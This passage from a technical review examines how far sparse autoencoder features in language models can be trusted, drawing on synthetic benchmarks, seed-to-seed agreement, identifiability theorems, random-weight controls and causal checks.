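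An accurate atom can also belong to a latent that doesn't detect its feature. The MCC compares only directions, so reassigning all the atoms to different latents would leave it unchanged. In a smaller synthetic test, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) checked features whose best atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of these atoms belonged to latents that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 77% in a deliberately weakened SAE. A recovery test therefore needs to check when latents fire as well as the directions of their atoms.

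Synthetic data can also test the scores used on language models. Chanin compared the 35 SAEs with controls that had random weights or a shuffled decoder, and with a perfect SAE built from the true features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the trained SAEs. At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) had almost no correlation with MCC. These results weaken the earlier evidence from SCR and TPP that nested dictionaries isolate concepts better, although direct comparison with the true features in SynthSAEBench still supports nesting.

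Sparse probing was a better measure, since SAEs with a higher MCC generally scored higher on it. But with 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE. An SAE with an MCC of 0.56 can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score.

### What a pass or a failure implies for language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. If an SAE can't recover features from data made of sparse sums of fixed directions, there is little reason to expect it to recover them in a language model, where the activations may not even have that structure. They conclude that the remaining problem lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption of linear features.

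The argument depends on the synthetic data being easier than real activations in every way that matters. Korznikov and colleagues' data may not be, because so many features are active in only 100 dimensions. SynthSAEBench has less interference, but its SAEs have room for only a quarter of the features, so hedging lowers the reconstruction error and a better optimizer would still move away from the true features. The failure shows that current training objectives don't favour recovery under these conditions, but not how an SAE would do on a language model with fewer features or weaker correlations.

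Passing a synthetic test implies less than failing one. TopK scored 99.9% on independent, equally common features, but 43% when the frequencies changed. Someone choosing a method could match the synthetic data to the real activations in dimension, mean and variance, but not in the number of features or their correlations, which are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

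SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models, including the good scores of Matryoshka SAEs despite poor reconstruction and the advantage of supervised probes. This is some evidence that its results carry over to language models. The evidence is limited because the language model scores come partly from the same indirect tests that performed badly in Chanin's comparison, and because different causes could produce the same ranking. The benchmark is more useful for showing how a method fails, as it did with matching pursuit, than for estimating the share of a language model's features that an SAE has found.

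## Judging features found in real language-model activations

Under a recovery theorem, if sparse features generated the activations in a certain way, then a certain kind of dictionary must match those features. Experimenters can create synthetic data that meets this condition, but nobody can directly check whether a language model's activations meet it, because that would require knowing the features in advance.

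Checking a theorem's assumptions on the learned latents rather than the true features can mislead. For example, Chen and colleagues' theorem requires that features seldom occur together. Faithful latents for "starts with S" and "short" would violate this, since the second never fires without the first. After absorption, the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short", so the two latents never fire together and the incorrect dictionary seems to meet the condition.

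The remaining tests are indirect, and most of them can refute a claim but not establish it. For example, an SAE that violates Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents isn't optimal, but satisfying the condition is only weak evidence for any claim.

### Agreement between training runs

The simplest test is to train again with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with two SAEs of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

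Only 42% of the latents were shared. The overlap was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Wider dictionaries and a larger k lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

Training with seven more seeds on Pythia-160M showed that the disagreement between runs isn't evenly spread across latents. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being absent from any other run, about 1% would be absent from all eight others, but about 35% were. Some latents therefore recur across runs, while many of those found in only one run are still easy to interpret. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but the latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

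Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much better agreement is attainable. They measure agreement with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) from the synthetic tests, computed between two learned dictionaries. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached an MCC of 0.80. When paired atoms were similar, a language model also judged their descriptions similar.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. An average of 0.80 doesn't show how many latents pass a threshold of 0.7, and it doesn't include the encoder rows. It also comes from a dictionary half as wide. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE, so 0.80 is closer to what tuning can achieve than to the agreement of a typical SAE.

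Studies disagree about which activation rule is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK at equal sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Tuning may explain part of the difference. In Song and colleagues' study, the L1 SAE had more latents that fired very rarely, and rare latents match their partners least closely. For TopK, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. A single score for a whole dictionary doesn't show this range, so someone who relies on one latent needs that latent's own similarity score.

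Shared random seeds can also create false agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They warn that a published match between latents in neighbouring layers probably depends on the shared seed.

More training data improves agreement between SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smallest sample.

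### The same atoms with different codes

Two runs can learn the same atoms and still activate different latents on the same token. Nelson and colleagues therefore call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and, for almost every input, nearly the same code. The same reordering of the latents, with sign changes allowed, must align both the dictionaries and the codes. The definition requires only that some bounds on the two differences exist. Large enough bounds almost always do, so the definition is informative only when the bounds are small.

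This measures agreement between runs, not recovery of true features. Nelson and colleagues make no claim about recovery and treat agreement as a minimum requirement for it.

#### The impossibility theorem

Their Theorem 3.2 says that a perfectly stable dictionary is not enough. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has a rival that reconstructs equally well and uses no more than k latents, but activates different ones. The proof needs only four atoms in a plane:

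(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5

The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms. It is also the sum of the last two, each multiplied by 0.75. Both codes are exact and use two latents each, but they have no latent in common. Every other point in the plane also has two such codes.

The theorem proves only that a dictionary with ambiguous codes exists. The abstract says that different runs are *likely* to disagree, but the evidence for that comes from experiments. In the example, writing (1, 0) with the last two atoms requires a negative value, which a standard SAE doesn't allow. An L1 penalty would also distinguish the two codes for (1, 1), whose L1 norms are 2 and 1.49. In the general construction, all the atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, the 4,096 atoms would span at most 40 of the 768 dimensions, so no SAE with such a dictionary would reconstruct a language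 model's activations well.

#### A condition on latents that fire

Classical restricted isometry would rule out such ambiguity, but it is infeasible to check because it covers every possible set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues' approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP) covers only sets that occur. For two random inputs, S is the set of latents active in either code, at most 80 when k = 40. As in the classical inequality, ‖Dz‖² must differ from ‖z‖² by at most a fraction δ of ‖z‖², but only for codes z whose non-zero entries lie in S. The dictionary can therefore contain both an atom and its near-opposite, as long as no two inputs bring them into the same S.

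Nelson and colleagues measure the condition by averaging (λᵢ − 1)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the atoms in S. For atoms of length one, this equals the sum of an atom's squared dot products with the others, averaged over S. But δ depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1, as they acknowledge. Suppose S has 80 atoms, two of which are exact opposites, and every other pair is perpendicular. The average is only 0.025, but δ is 1, so the condition fails.

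On Pythia-160M, the paper reports a mean squared deviation of 0.183 for TopK and 0.114 for a version trained to keep this value low. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.103. The largest deviation, δ, is at least the root mean square, so it must be at least 0.34 even for the better of the two. The mean squared deviation alone would guarantee a δ below 1 only if it were under 0.0125. These measurements therefore don't establish the paper's claim that learned dictionaries satisfy the condition.

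#### The near-identifiability theorem

Theorem 3.6 gives explicit bounds for two SAEs that satisfy aRIP at level δ. Let ε be the largest reconstruction error on any input, and B the greatest length of an activation. The bounds also depend on how varied the codes are. Take k inputs that have the same active latents as one another in each SAE, and let ζ be the smallest singular value of the matrix of their codes. It is zero if one code is a weighted sum of the others. Define

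α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k · ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

If ρ is at most √(1 − δ)/4, every atom in one SAE lies within 2ρ of its partner in the other, and the two codes for any input differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k · ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ)

Both bounds go to zero as ε does. The proof first shows that latents that fire together in one SAE span nearly the same subspace as some set of latents in the other. It then takes two sets that share exactly one latent and identifies that latent's atom from the line where their subspaces intersect. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness proof also matched atoms through intersections, but this proof allows for error and covers only the combinations of latents that occur.

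The theorem applies only when reconstructions are very accurate. For activations of length one, as in the experiments, the most favourable case is δ = 0. No code is then longer than about 1, so ζ can't exceed about 1. For k = 40, the condition on ρ then requires ε to be at most 0.0066 on every input. The most accurate SAE in the paper has a mean squared error of 0.148 on Pythia-160M, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38, nearly 60 times the limit. A larger δ or a realistic ζ makes the limit stricter. The value of ζ that the proof guarantees for 4,096 atoms is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰, because the proof allows for the second SAE dividing the inputs among all possible sets of 40 latents.

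Nelson and colleagues also changed the proof after the paper was accepted. While translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, they found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak, so they replaced it and repaired the argument. The computer check covers a version without probabilities and assumes a step that the written proof derives from the new assumption.

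#### Results on Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK keeps the k values with the largest absolute values, so codes can be negative. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the penalty on overlapping atoms. The last version also replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps that each correct the previous code. All have 4,096 latents and k = 40 and are trained on the same text.

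| SAE | Squared error | Similarity of paired atoms | Overlap of active sets | Difference between codes | Overlap with a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For TopK, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents agree. If a researcher listed a token's active latents, more than 40% of the list would change after retraining, even though the paired atoms have an average similarity of 0.81.

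Some of these differences are harmless. If two latents are almost tied for 40th place, a tiny change swaps them, but neither contributes much. Measuring the difference between codes as a share of their length gives such swaps little weight. The SAE with the five-step encoder reconstructs best of the four. It is more stable than TopK by this measure, but the least stable of the four by the other two.

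The results don't support dictionary conditioning as the main remedy. The last column uses codes computed from each learned dictionary by a separate search, orthogonal matching pursuit. The overlap penalty raised agreement for these codes from 0.398 to 0.472, but lowered it for the SAE's own encoder from 0.631 to 0.526. Allowing negative values produced the largest gain. On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms, the five-step version had an overlap of 0.997, so its failure on Pythia must come from something the synthetic data lack. Nelson and colleagues suspect the optimization, but say the cause could also be too few latents.

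### How a stable dictionary can be wrong

Training runs use the same data and loss, so they can all learn the same wrong features. Suppose every run learns the absorbing atoms p and (p + c)/√2 in place of the true directions p and c. The runs then agree perfectly, but the true features have similarities of 1 and 0.71 with their atoms, an average of 0.85. Song and colleagues describe agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. That was true in their synthetic tests, but in this example agreement is higher than recovery.

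In this case, the absorbing dictionary can meet an assumption of the near-identifiability theorem that the correct dictionary can't. The theorem assumes that for each latent, some two inputs have that latent and no other in common. But any two inputs that activate a faithful latent for "short" also activate the latent for "starts with S". Ghosh and colleagues similarly found in practice that agreement rose with more training data, but absorption did not systematically fall. SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

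Every run might learn a single atom for the sum of two features that always occur together, because reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

A latent may also be correct even if other runs don't find it. If a network had 16,384 features and each SAE had room for 4,096, every run could recover a different random quarter of the features. Every atom would then be correct, but two runs would share only about 25% of their atoms. The readable latents that appear in only one run are consistent with this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that do recur from run to run. This suggests another explanation, that the subspace might be a real property of the activations while the choice of atoms inside it is arbitrary. Instability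 refutes the claim that an SAE has found the definitive list of features, but it doesn't settle whether a given latent is a real feature.

### Controls with random weights

SAEs trained on models with random weights serve as a control, showing how high a score can get when the model has learned no features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score a description, the language model read passages with marked tokens and judged whether the marks showed where that latent activates.

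For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a stricter control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This suggests that the randomized networks scored above chance because the same word still enters as the same vector each time, so its activations resemble each other and an SAE can learn a latent for it. "Fires on the word *often*" correctly describes such a latent, even though the network hasn't learned anything.

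Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomized networks differ in how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, while in randomized ones most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They argue that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

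In other experiments, trained and random networks differed more clearly. Bricken and colleagues found this difference in interpretability scores for one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that they also saw a gap in their smallest models, though it narrowed as model size increased, and that concepts in chess needn't be sparse in the way words are. The random-network control is worth running for each model and score because results from one setting may not carry over to another.

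Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs whose atoms stayed at their random starting directions, others whose encoder rows did, and a third kind whose atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their start. These baselines scored almost as well as normal SAEs:

| Score | Baselines | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
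| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third kind is only partly random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in some perpendicular direction, five times the 0.12 that was enough for the "short" latent to carry the whole first-letter signal. The encoder was also free to learn. The results therefore show that an SAE can score well on all four tests with inaccurate atoms, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

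The choice of training tokens also affects the interpretability score. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations for diversity instead of at random, the score rose in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction usually got worse.

### Whether the network uses a latent

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends three checks on how the network itself uses a feature, which none of the tests so far examines. A latent is necessary if deleting it removes the concept from the model's responses, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour. It is specific if its effect matches the concept and nothing else changes.

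A latent can fail the first check even when the network uses the feature. Deleting the S latent doesn't change the model's answer for "short", because the SAE has put the first-letter information in the latent for "short". A backup route in the network could also keep the answer unchanged. Passing the checks isn't conclusive either, because an edit can act through a route that is normally inactive, as Makelov and colleagues' example showed.

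Benchmarks combine such checks into scores for a whole SAE, which provide little information about individual latents. When Ghosh and colleagues trained their smallest SAEs on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million, the scores for sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) stayed close to those of the reference SAE, though only 2% of the latents had a strict match in it. Two almost entirely different sets of latents can evidently perform about equally well on these tasks. The scores for removing spurious correlations and for unlearning a topic varied more, but did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of data. The four SAEs that Nelson and colleagues compared also had similar probing accuracies, between 0.906 and 0.909, despite large differences in stability.

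Simple baselines are a stricter standard, and SAEs have often performed worse than them, including linear probes in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, in which SAEs underperformed on downstream tasks. These results count against using SAEs for the tasks tested, but they are weaker evidence about recovery. A probe has labels for the one concept it must detect, while an SAE has to divide its latents among everything in the text, so even a correct dictionary could perform worse if it had too few latents.

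### Sets of latents

Many explanations of a model's behaviour treat the full set of active latents as a list of the concepts present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this reading in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If it is correct, adding a compatible detail to a phrase should add latents and leave the existing ones unchanged, since a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel.

In a toy model, when two true features were active together, the set of active latents in a wide enough SAE was close to the union of the sets activated by each feature alone.

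For language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences of phrases in the frame "This is a …", each phrase a noun preceded by up to five adjectives. They counted how many of the latents active on the noun in the plain phrase stopped firing as they added adjectives. They report that the added adjectives change the concept little for a person but change the set of latents substantially.

Latents could be lost because of the SAE or because of the network. In the SAE, a more specific latent may have absorbed the lost one, or the feature may have weakened slightly and no longer pass the activation threshold. To tell these cases apart, Bolik and colleagues compared the lost latents' values before the activation rule was applied. A value just below zero suggests weak evidence for the feature, while a strongly negative one suggests suppression. The network may also represent a shovel differently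 after reading "yellow", in which case even a faithful SAE should lose latents. With TopK, some loss is unavoidable because k is fixed and each new latent displaces an old one.

The sets also reproduced human categories no better than cosine similarity between the activations did. Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap of their active latents, and compared the groups with categories from psychology experiments. Within a category, the overlap barely correlated with how typical people find each member. The activations also predict typicality poorly, so the weak correlation may reflect the network more than the SAE. Even an SAE that recovered the network's features perfectly would reproduce any difference between those features and human concepts.

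### What each claim needs

The table lists claims that people make about a latent or a dictionary, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Whether a theorem supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary reconstructs the activations | Error on new text, and the model's loss when it runs on the reconstructions | None needed, since anyone can measure it |
| The latent detects a concept | Labelled examples, including some on which the latent is silent | No, and absorption predicts misses for general concepts |
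| The latent reflects something the network learned | A comparison with SAEs on randomized copies of the network | No |
| Retraining would give the same atom | Several seeds, with the similarity reported for this latent | Nelson and colleagues' theorem, at errors far below those of current SAEs |
| Retraining would give the same codes | Overlap of active sets and size of the difference, after pairing latents | The same theorem, with the same limit |
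| The active latents are a list of the concepts present | Latents that stay active when compatible details are added | No |
| The network uses the feature | Deletion and activation with the predicted effects, compared with other directions | No, because recovery theorems concern only the activations |
| The atom is a true feature | Knowledge of how the features generate the activations, which nobody has | Uniqueness and recovery theorems, under assumptions that nobody can verify on a language model |
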